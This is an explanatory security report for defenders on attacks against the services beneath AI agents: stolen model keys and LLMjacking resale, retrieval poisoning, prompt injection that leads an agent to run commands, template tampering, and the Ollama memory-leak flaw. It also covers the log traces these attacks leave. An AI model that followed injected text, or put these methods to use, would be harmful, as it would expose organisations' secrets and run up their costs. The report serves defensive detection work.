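# Attacks on the AI infrastructure beneath agents, and how to detect them

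## The services an agent depends on and the ways they are attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Other services run the model, route requests to it, store the documents it uses and pass its decisions to other systems. Each is ordinary server software with passwords, network ports and bugs. An attacker who breaks into one of them can read a company's documents or spend its money without having to manipulate the model. Most of the well-documented cases date from 2026, including poisoned releases of the gateway software LiteLLM in March and a breach at the vector database host Qdrant Cloud late in the year.

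An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is usually responsible for defence. This team collects telemetry, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Telemetry is the records that systems send to the team, such as process, network, login and request logs. To know which records matter, a SOC needs to understand how the services work together.

### One request, layer by layer

When a clerk asks a company's agent why a supplier's invoice is still unpaid, the question goes first to the orchestration layer, the software that runs the agent's steps, passes data between them and calls tools. This layer holds the conversation so far, the standing instructions to the model and, usually, the passwords for every system the agent can use. It often has permission to run code too, because some workflow steps are small scripts. Employees reach it through a chat page and developers through an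 editing interface, where anyone who can change a workflow can often change what the server executes. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, teams often keep an agent's credentials in poorly protected configuration files, although secure vaults exist for the purpose.

Next the orchestration layer looks for relevant documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching stored text related to a question and giving it to the model with the question. The search works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together; a separate, smaller model produces it. The vector store is a database that keeps the embeddings of the company's documents, often with their source text, and finds those nearest to a query. A common measure of nearness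 is the cosine of the angle between two lists **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. A question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against a passage at (−0.6, 0.8), so the store returns the first passage. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

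In a sound deployment, only the orchestration layer and the job that loads new documents can connect to the vector store. This restriction matters because, as MITRE warns, such a store can include most of an organisation's internal documents, and sometimes passwords typed into them.

The orchestration layer now combines the instructions, the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt and sends it to a model endpoint, the network address where a model receives requests and returns answers. In larger organisations that address often belongs to a model gateway, such as LiteLLM, a proxy between applications and model providers that holds keys, routes requests and enforces budgets. The purchasing agent identifies itself with a virtual key that the gateway issued only to that application. The gateway checks the budget and replaces the virtual key with the provider key, the secret that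 the model provider uses to identify and bill the company. It may also log the prompt and the answer. Every application in the company must be able to reach the gateway, and the gateway must be able to reach providers over the internet, so a single break-in there can expose every team's keys.

If the company hosts its own model, the gateway forwards the prompt to an inference server, a program such as Ollama or vLLM that loads the model and computes its answers. The server holds the model's weights, runs on expensive graphics processors and keeps current users' prompts in memory. Only the gateway, or a developer on the same machine, has a reason to connect. Some of these programs require no login by default, on the assumption that strangers cannot reach them. If an operator opens the port to the internet without adding a login, strangers can connect too.

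The model replies with a request to look up the invoice in the accounting system. The orchestration layer carries out the request, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling external tools through tool servers. A tool server sends the agent a list of its tools, with a description of each for the model to read, and executes the agent's calls. It therefore needs credentials for the system it connects to, and some tool servers can also run commands on the machine that hosts them. The orchestration layer adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model. After one or more such rounds, the clerk learns that the invoice is waiting for a manager's approval.

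### What an attacker gains

Attackers can use the same break-in technique for different goals, and the goal usually determines what a SOC has to do first, such as replace keys, notify customers or rebuild a server. The attacks fall into six groups according to what the attacker gains.

Attackers can use someone else's model access without permission, through stolen keys or open endpoints, and leave the victim with the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Many attackers value secrets more, because a password found in an agent's settings gives access to systems that have nothing to do with AI. Attackers can also gain stored data, which includes documents, conversations and private model weights. The gain most particular to AI systems is influence over answers. One way to get it is retrieval poisoning, which means placing text in a retrieval store so that the system fetches it and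 the model's answer or action changes.

Remote code execution, which means making a server run an attacker's program from across a network, tends to give the attacker the other gains too, because a program running on the gateway can read whatever the gateway can read. Attackers often test for it with an out-of-band callback, a connection from the victim's server to an attacker's address that confirms the attack worked. Defenders often find the clearest evidence in process ancestry, the record of which program started which. An inference server seldom needs to start a command shell. The sixth gain is loss of service, which an attacker may want for extortion or may cause by accident while stealing computing time.

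| Gain | Orchestration layer and tool servers | Vector store | Model gateway | Inference server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Victim's agents run the attacker's tasks | Little to gain | Requests on stolen virtual or provider keys | Free queries to an open endpoint |
| Secrets | Passwords for connected systems | Database keys; passwords left in documents | Provider keys of every team | Keys in memory or settings |
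| Stored data | Conversations and workflow results | Documents and their embeddings | Logged prompts and answers | Prompts in memory; private weights |
| Influence over answers | Altered instructions or tool descriptions | Planted passages | Requests diverted to another model | Altered or replaced model |
| Code execution | Abused script steps and tools | Flaw in the database server | Flaw in the gateway or a poisoned package | Flaw in handling requests or model files |
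| Loss of service | Endless loops; deleted workflows | Deleted collections | Exhausted budgets; all applications cut off | Overloaded processors |

Some of these attacks depend on a software flaw. A disclosed flaw normally has a public identifier called a CVE number, which lets a SOC check whether the company runs an affected version. A CVE number establishes that a flaw exists, but not that anyone has used it. Evidence of use comes from victims or from honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to record what attackers do. Honeypots have no real users and few defences, so their counts are little guide to how often the same attempts succeed elsewhere. Security firms run many of the honeypots and sell protection against the attacks they report, so it matters who produced each figure and how they counted.

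Other attacks use a stolen key that is still valid or a port that nobody closed. They need no software flaw, so a list of missing patches won't reveal either problem.

### Prompt injection and attacks on the services

Prompt injection, unlike an attack on the services, targets how the model interprets its input. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. The text may come directly from a user or indirectly through a web page or document that the model reads. Language models receive instructions and documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attack on the services goes through the software around the model, so it would succeed even if the model could perfectly distinguish instructions from documents.

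Attackers can combine conventional attacks with prompt injection. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant with much the same layout as the purchasing agent, and divides each attack into a precondition, an execution step and an impact. In one path, the attacker uses a conventional network attack to get between the user and the system, then injects a prompt through that channel, and patient records leak. An attacker can also inject a prompt indirectly by compromising a knowledge source the model reads. An intruder with write access to the purchasing agent's vector store, for example, could plant a passage that the model later reads as company policy. The paper finds that most threats converge on a few dominant paths with shared choke points. Its exploitability scores come from comparable CVEs and, where none existed, from assumptions, so the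 finding can inform where to put defences but doesn't show how often such attacks occur.

A less obvious attack through the inference server alters the template that assembles the prompt. Some model file formats store this template alongside the weights. An attacker who changes it can insert standing instructions without altering the weights, so checking only the weights would not reveal the change. MITRE added this technique to ATLAS in July 2026.

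An attack can also run in the opposite direction, starting with text. Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to run a command. If the agent has a command-line tool and the model complies, the orchestration layer runs the command with its own permissions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) calls this "policy-level remote code execution", in which the attacker gets the effect of remote code execution without a classical flaw in any program. There is no CVE number to look up or patch to install, so the remedy is to remove the tool or restrict it. Other attacks use injected text to reach a genuine bug. In some agent frameworks, for example, a chain of function calls passes the model's output straight to a function that executes code. An analyst who finds an unexpected command on an agent's server therefore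 has to check what the model had just read as well as who had connected.

### MITRE's catalogues and the OWASP lists

Most security teams label alerts with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's immediate goals. The current version, version 20, dates from 13 October 2026. Its section on company networks contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI. Fourteen of its 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK; the other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

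*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques from a project with banks, security vendors and other firms, and has moved to monthly releases. Each technique also has a maturity label, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized", the last for techniques seen in real attacks. These labels are useful for setting priorities. Access through a model's interface is labeled "Realized", while harvesting credentials from a retrieval store is "Demonstrated" and poisoning the data behind an agent's tool is only "Feasible".

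The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes ranked lists of risks. OWASP (2026) released its current Top 10 for applications built on language models on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model more permissions or autonomy than it needs), supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (the runaway use of costly computation), misinformation, hidden context exposure (the leaking of instructions that users are not meant to see), vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. OWASP (2025) issued a companion list for agents in December 2025 under the title "for 2026". It covers the model as an actor with tools and memory, while the list for language model applications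 treats the model as a component of an application. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most entries on the agent list to incidents, such as leaked credentials that let agents operate beyond their intended scope.

The nearest entries for each of the six gains are as follows. The fit is approximate throughout.

| Gain | MITRE ATLAS | MITRE ATT&CK | OWASP language-model list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list |
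|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004) | Unbounded consumption | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Secrets | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083); RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Credential Access (tactic TA0006) | Sensitive information disclosure | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Stored data | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | Sensitive information disclosure; vector and embedding weaknesses | Agent goal hijack |
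| Influence over answers | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099); AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Data Manipulation (T1565) | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning |
| Code execution | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049); AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Supply chain; improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
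| Loss of service | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029); Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Endpoint Denial of Service (T1499) | Unbounded consumption | Cascading failures |

ATT&CK is least specific about LLMjacking, the theft of model use. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) puts it in one sub-technique with the abuse of email and text-message services, and classes the harm as a loss of availability, even though the victim's service may keep running normally while the bill grows. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* is a separate, more specific entry for abuse of the models AWS hosts, and it lists the log events to watch. ATLAS has a related gap, because its Cost Harvesting technique covers attackers who run up a bill to hurt the victim but expressly excludes those who want the computing power for themselves. Its entry for exploiting a public-facing application is broader still and would cover both a memory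 leak in an inference server and a takeover of a vector database.

None of the twenty OWASP entry titles mentions a gateway or an inference server. The entry on unbounded consumption covers both theft and overload. Invicti, which sells application-security testing, quotes it in the post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) as including costs that attackers cause through "crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows". The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses likewise groups together planted passages, extracted data and leaks between customers who share a database.

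The ranking also needs to be read with care. For the first time, OWASP combined its members' vote with recorded incidents, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Invicti puts the record at 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to defenders working hard on prompt injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach the databases. Another possible explanation is that vulnerability databases list flaws in products, and an injection against one company's agent often involves no product flaw to list. If so, the incident data favour the kind of server bug that the OWASP titles do not name.

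Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with 65.3 per cent coverage. This figure is weakly supported because a generative model drafted the threats and one certified professional did the initial review. The paper also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's score.

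MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes an ATT&CK release that split the Defense Evasion tactic, but the July edition of ATLAS still has the single old tactic. Because the catalogues can differ in this way, a SOC that tags alerts using both needs to record the edition beside each tag.

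## Stolen model access: Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In January 2026 Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, described a campaign that ran LLMjacking as a business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes three parts of the campaign: a scanner that found open endpoints, a validator that tested them and a marketplace that resold the access.

### Finding, checking and reselling endpoints

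The scanner was a distributed set of bots looking for inference servers and MCP tool servers. Much of the searching was easy because Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines, already list servers by port and software. Ollama normally listens on port 11434, and many programs that copy OpenAI's request format listen on port 8000. Attackers also targeted test machines with public addresses and customer-service chatbots that had no login or request limit. Pillar reports that attempts began within hours of an endpoint appearing in the search engines' results.

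The validator then tested each candidate server, first with placeholder keys of the kind developers leave in sample code, since a server that accepts a made-up key will accept anyone. It also requested each server's list of models and assessed the quality of their answers, which a reseller needs to know to set a price. These tests came two to eight hours after public scanning, on average. Cohen and Fogel infer that the operators either watched the public scan results or ran their own scanners.

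The marketplace, silver.inc, called itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway". It offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the retail price, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Its servers were in the Netherlands with a "bulletproof" host (one that ignores abuse complaints). To customers, it would have looked much like a legitimate gateway, with one address and one key for many models. An open Ollama server can supply only the models its owner has downloaded, so such a large catalogue probably also depended on stolen provider keys or other companies' open gateways. Pillar's overview doesn't break down the supply.

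### What the honeypot counted

Pillar's evidence comes from a honeypot that imitated common configuration mistakes in AI infrastructure. It recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar gives the average as 972 a day, and a parallel version of the report by Cohen and Fogel gives the period as 40 days. But 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day, and an average of 972 implies about 36 days. Pillar doesn't explain the difference. The honeypot may have been offline for four days, or "40 days" may be rounded. The gap is only about 11 per cent, but the total is safer to quote than the daily rate.

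The parallel version of Pillar's report attributes the 35,000 sessions to several groups. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was mapping MCP tool servers, probably to reach the file systems and databases behind them. Pillar found no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* nevertheless associates all the sessions with the marketplace operation. Neither version of Pillar's report gives silver.inc's share.

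Session counts are also a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one persistent scanner can account for most of a honeypot's total. GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, reported in the same month that its Ollama honeypots had logged 91,403 sessions since October 2025. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions in eleven days by sending harmless questions to more than 70 model endpoints.

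### How firm the attribution is

Pillar attributes the operation to someone using the alias "Hecker". The most direct evidence is silver.inc's administration page, which displays a greeting under that name. Pillar also found that silver.inc shares nameservers and email-authentication settings with nexeonai.com, a service that others have publicly accused of flooding competitors with traffic. The shared nameservers are weak evidence, because Cloudflare assigns the same ones to many unrelated customers. The thousands of abuse complaints against the hosting company may also concern other customers.

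The link between the marketplace and the attacks on the honeypot is based on network addresses and timing. The validator used an address in the same block of 256 addresses as silver.inc. That is good evidence of a common operator, especially when the hosting provider is small, but it doesn't show that silver.inc sold access to hijacked servers. Pillar's overview doesn't describe a test purchase whose traffic reached the honeypot, which would have shown this.

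Pillar has linked an alias to a marketplace fairly well but has not established a legal identity. Neither Pillar's report nor SecurityWeek's article, which relies on Pillar throughout, includes a reply from the operator.

### From stolen cloud keys to hijacked agents

In May 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run a victim's paid models. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that Sysdig estimated at the time that a hypothetical worst-case attack would cost the victim $46,000 a day. In an early case described by the security company Wiz, attackers broke into an exposed website built with the Laravel framework, copied its cloud credentials and tried to access Anthropic's Claude models.

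At first, attackers used only the models that the victim had already enabled. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, from September 2024, found attackers using stolen credentials to enable more models, so even a company that used no AI could receive a bill. Sysdig raised its estimate of the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day. Some buyers of the stolen access were people banned by model providers or entities in sanctioned countries.

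In December 2024, Microsoft filed a civil suit in Virginia against unnamed defendants in one such network, which it calls Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to access Azure OpenAI accounts, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, and the seizure helped it gather evidence about the people involved. Pillar, working from a honeypot, had no comparable way to identify the people behind the aliases.

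The resale trade has continued. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). They were in the Americas and Asia Pacific, and worked in financial services, retail, technology and transport. Google's upper figure is $1m (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*), the total some victims reached before anyone cut off the access (David, 2026, *LLMjacking*). David also describes Jet Night, which sells unlimited use for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. The reported losses were actually incurred, which makes them better evidence than Sysdig's projections. But companies tend to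 call in Mandiant when the damage is serious, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

In 2026 researchers also began to catch attackers using hijacked models to plan intrusions. On 12 June Sysdig observed someone connecting an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct it. One stage identified the software on a target and another matched it to known flaws. Later stages drafted an exploit and searched captured files for passwords, while a controlling stage repeated the process until the tool could run commands on the target. During the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the developer added some stages and rewrote others.

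Clark's evidence suggests that the developer was aiming the tool at practice targets, although several news accounts of LLMjacking treat this as an attack on outsiders. Every target was on a private network. Some were invented applications that the developer had set up for practice, and others were in an address range used by Hack The Box, a training service for security testers. Clark accepts that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, but using a stranger's server to build it is still theft.

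Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a clearer case of a third party at risk. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, placed decoy inference servers, gateways and agents with several cloud providers and recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts of all kinds. In one, someone had set up Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, to use a decoy as its model and attack a live French shopping site. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Repeated commands to retry suggest a person was steering it. Zenity doesn't report that the agent got into the site. Another group had made a decoy the fallback for its system of five agents after its paid credit ran out.

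In October, Symantec published findings on a more ambitious design. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the operators of an agent sent its entire prompt to a Symantec honeypot, thinking it was a working model. The prompt, which came with about 74 tool definitions, contained instructions to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps and without human approval. The honeypot recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so Symantec has evidence of the operators' intent but not of a completed attack. The same honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests, most of them routine probing or attempts with stolen keys.

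The owner of a hijacked endpoint will find this use harder to notice than a large bill. In a design like the one Sysdig captured, the model only proposes each step, and the attacker's own software sends the traffic. The target's logs show the attacker's address, so nobody has a reason to contact the company whose server ran the model.

### How many endpoints are open

Clark cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries, which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys collected over 293 days. The news site The Hacker News reported it on 29 January 2026. Other scans have produced very different numbers. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* compares an independent researcher's count from April 2026 with one by Cisco's research group Talos from seven months earlier. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026)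 reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a privacy-software company, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September, of which only 2 per cent had a login at the web-server level.

| Date | Collector | Count | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos | 1,139 | Ollama servers listed in Shodan |
| January 2026 | SentinelOne and Censys | About 175,000 | Ollama servers seen over 293 days |
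| April 2026 | Independent researcher | About 25,000 | Ollama servers open to the internet |
| September 2026 | Mysterium VPN | 36,769 | Exposed AI endpoints |

The numbers don't form a trend. The April report describes a 22-fold increase since Cisco's survey, but the January figure, which came between them, is seven times the April one. Differences in method explain more of the variation than growth does. A count built up over 293 days includes servers that ran for only a week, and it can include the same server several times because home and cloud machines often change address. Cisco's count of 1,139 can confirm only that the problem exists, though Clark calls it corroboration of the 175,000.

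Scans overcount in other ways. Honeypots such as Pillar's are built to look like open servers, so a scanner may include them. Many real servers respond to a scan but have no model loaded, and even those that list a model may not answer a prompt. Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and only 31 per cent answered. Mysterium's 2 per cent covers only servers with a login at the web-server level. Some of the other 98 per cent may still demand a key before they run a prompt, so they are not necessarily all free to use.

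Scans miss servers on unusual ports, servers that block known scanners, and endpoints that respond only to the right domain name. They also can't detect stolen keys. The true supply of stolen access could therefore be larger than any of these counts, even if most of the listed servers are useless.

Besides running free queries on an open Ollama server, a stranger can delete its models, fill its disk with new ones, or create a model with standing instructions they choose, as insecurestack notes in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. These are all ordinary functions of Ollama and don't require a flaw in its code.

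### The daily cost of one stolen key

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. They set one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model generates. With prices given per million tokens, the cost of a stolen key is:

daily cost = requests per day × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

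CyberInsider reports that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests on 11 July 2024 to Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models. That gives a realistic request rate of about 59 a minute. The requests may have involved more than one stolen account, but one program can easily send requests at that rate. This example uses the prices Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A company estimating its own exposure would need the current price of the most expensive model its key can reach.

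Suppose the buyers of the stolen access use it to chat, and an average request has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Each request costs 1 cent for input and 1.25 cents for output, so 85,000 requests a day cost about $1,900. An agent sends much more per request because it resends its work history to the model at every step. With 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, a request costs 30 cents and the daily total is $25,500. At that price, a daily bill of $100,000 takes about 333,000 requests, or 231 a minute.

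Google's figure of $100,000 in a day is therefore plausible for one key with a high usage limit, if many buyers or agents share it. Providers often discount input repeated across requests, which would reduce an agent's bill. The account's usage limit matters most in the formula because it caps the number of tokens a thief can use. A self-hosted server has no per-token bill, but its owner pays for the electricity and gets slower service.

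### Copying a model through its endpoint

Someone with access to an endpoint can also copy the model behind it by sending a very large number of questions, saving the answers and training another model to reproduce them. This process is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most commercial providers forbid customers to build competing models this way. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) notes that the copying goes through legitimate routes. The copier may have a valid account and pay for every request, in which case the model's developer bears the loss and no customer sees an unexpected bill.

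Providers began to publish figures in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. By September, Google was reporting campaigns that sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts, according to the technology site Techzine. These figures don't measure growth, because the first describes a single campaign and the second describes the largest of many.

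In the most detailed report, Anthropic alleged in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers exceed in a day. A limit on each account would hardly have affected such a campaign, so a provider has to look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions.

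Outsiders can't check these counts because only the providers have the logs, and the providers compete with the companies they accuse. Purpose is also hard to infer from traffic, since a customer who is testing a model or generating training examples for a permitted use may send much the same questions as someone trying to copy the model.

LLMjacking resellers can also serve people who want to copy a model. A marketplace that spreads requests over many stolen keys gives them cheap access and hides the copying among other customers' traffic. The provider's records may then make it look as if a company whose key was stolen did the copying.

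### The traces in the logs

Most thieves test a key before they use or sell it, and the tests leave records in the victim's cloud account. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the research firm Entro deliberately leaked working AWS keys. Bots found the keys, checked what they permitted, listed the available models and then tried to run one.

The monitoring company Datadog described the routine in more detail in October 2026. According to a summary by O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account, the attacker's program first confirms that the key is valid and then requests the list of models in several regions. It sends a very short prompt, often just "ping", and limits the exchange to four tokens so that the test costs almost nothing. Some tools also look up the account's remaining credit to estimate what the key is worth. An application in normal operation is already set up to use a particular model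 and seldom needs to take these steps. Developers do sometimes list models, so the sequence is a better sign of an attack than any single step.

Some attackers check permissions without sending a test prompt. Wiz found a script that did this for several AI services, probably to avoid attention. A SOC that monitors only prompt logs would miss these checks, but they would appear in the cloud account's general log. Datadog has published an alert rule for that log, *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key*, which focuses on keys that never expire, the kind most useful to a thief.

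Once the abuse begins, requests may come from countries or cloud regions where the company has no operations, and the client software may change. Datadog found that attackers prefer Bedrock's Converse interface because it works the same way with every model, so its sudden appearance in an account whose applications use a different interface is worth investigating. Failed requests can also indicate abuse. The tool that Sysdig captured requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from an Ollama server, which cannot supply them, and a legitimate user would have no reason to do the same.

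An intruder with enough permissions can tamper with the logs. VPN Central's *Researchers outline eight AWS Bedrock attack paths* reports a warning from the security company XM Cyber that attackers could delete entries from the prompt log to hide their activity, or redirect the log to storage they control and read the company's prompts. AWS leaves this log off by default, so a missing log may mean only that nobody turned it on. But changes to the logging settings appear in the account's general log, and few administrators make them often.

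Open self-hosted servers are the hardest to monitor. Clark notes that an owner who doesn't know a server is exposed is unlikely to read its logs, and may notice only that the processors are busy. If logs exist, Pillar recommends checking them for placeholder keys and for single IP addresses that try several kinds of AI software in turn.

Every victim of a stolen provider key eventually sees the spending, but billing data can arrive hours after the requests. At $100,000 a day, a six-hour delay costs $25,000. Token counts from the provider or the gateway are available sooner, and an alert on them can help the SOC stop the loss earlier if it has a baseline of normal use.

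## Flaws in inference servers: the Ollama memory leak

The Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482 let anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server copy parts of its memory, including other people's prompts and any passwords held there. Without such a flaw, strangers on an open server can only use Ollama's intended functions, such as running queries for free. Cyera, which sells data-security products, discovered the flaw and named it "Bleeding Llama".

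### How the leak worked

Ollama users can create a model by uploading a file of weights in the GGUF format, and Ollama can convert the weights to a different precision before saving the model. The file stores the weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers, and lists each tensor's dimensions separately from its numbers. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the conversion code multiplied the listed dimensions to calculate how many numbers to read, but never checked that the file contained that many.

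An attacker could therefore declare a large tensor and supply very little data. Cyera's test file declared a million numbers but held only a fraction of them. At two bytes per number, the server read about 2 MB, most of it from memory beyond the file's data. This is called an out-of-bounds heap read, and the heap is where a running program keeps its working data. Ollama is written mostly in Go, which normally halts a program before it reads past the end of its data, but the conversion code used Go's "unsafe" package, which switches that protection off.

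Two ordinary features of Ollama made the bug much more useful to an attacker. One of its precision conversions loses no information, so the stolen bytes reached the new model file intact. Ollama can also upload a model to another server, and it took the destination from the model's name without checking it. The whole attack took three requests and required no login.

In Cyera's test, the leaked memory contained users' prompts, other models' system prompts, and environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts). Operators often store keys in these variables. An agent's prompts also contain tool results, so source code and customer records can leak too.

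Cyera says an attacker could extract the entire heap, but its demonstration supports a narrower claim. Each read returns the memory after one buffer, so what an attacker gets depends partly on luck, and they may have to repeat the attack. A very long read could also reach memory the program doesn't own and crash the server.

### Exposure and evidence of use

All versions before 0.17.1 have the flaw, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). The fix compares each tensor's declared size with the file's length before reading, and adds a second check in the conversion code.

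Sources disagree about whether strangers can reach an Ollama installation by default. Cyera says Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default and estimates that 300,000 servers are exposed. The official record gives the default as 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can use. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Ollama's documentation for the same default. Ollama's container image listens on all interfaces, which may explain Cyera's statement. Many owners also change the setting so that colleagues can connect.

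A local-only setting can also fail. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used DNS rebinding to exploit a flaw in NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw and reach Ollama. In DNS rebinding, a malicious website changes the IP address its domain name points to, so that a visitor's browser sends requests to a program on a private machine or network. The researchers used this access to alter a model's behaviour persistently, not to read memory.

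Owners also heard about the memory leak late. Cyera reported it on 2 February 2026, and Ollama had a fix on 25 February. Cyera then asked MITRE for a CVE number but had no result by late April, when it turned to Echo, another organisation that can assign them. The public record appeared on 4 May. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites Echo as saying that the release notes didn't identify the update as a security fix. For the 68 days between the fix and the public record, a SOC that checked its software against the CVE list would have missed the flaw, although anyone who studied the published code change could have worked it out.

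The severity rating can also delay patching. The flaw scores 9.1 out of 10 ("critical") under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, but 8.8 ("high") under version 4.0. NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, in the American government's vulnerability database, shows the lower score. A company that patches critical flaws first could leave this one until later if its scanner uses that score.

No confirmed attack through the flaw is known. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 4 May, but only about an hour after the flaw's record appeared. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a guest post written by Suiche's AI agent, reports that exploit code was circulating by 10 May. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because many owners of open servers keep no useful logs.

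Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that honeypots received a few dozen requests, from three IP addresses, meant to make Ollama connect to an outside server. Most used the function for downloading models, but some tried the upload function through which Bleeding Llama sends data out. These requests were meant only to trigger an out-of-band callback and didn't steal memory.

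The other evidence comes from the security company Rapid7, which scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of them had signs of outsiders in their model lists, including 1,817 with models loaded from a bare IP address. A model left behind by Bleeding Llama could look much like these, because its name would also contain the attacker's address, but the attacker could also have deleted the model.

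### Reading memory and running code

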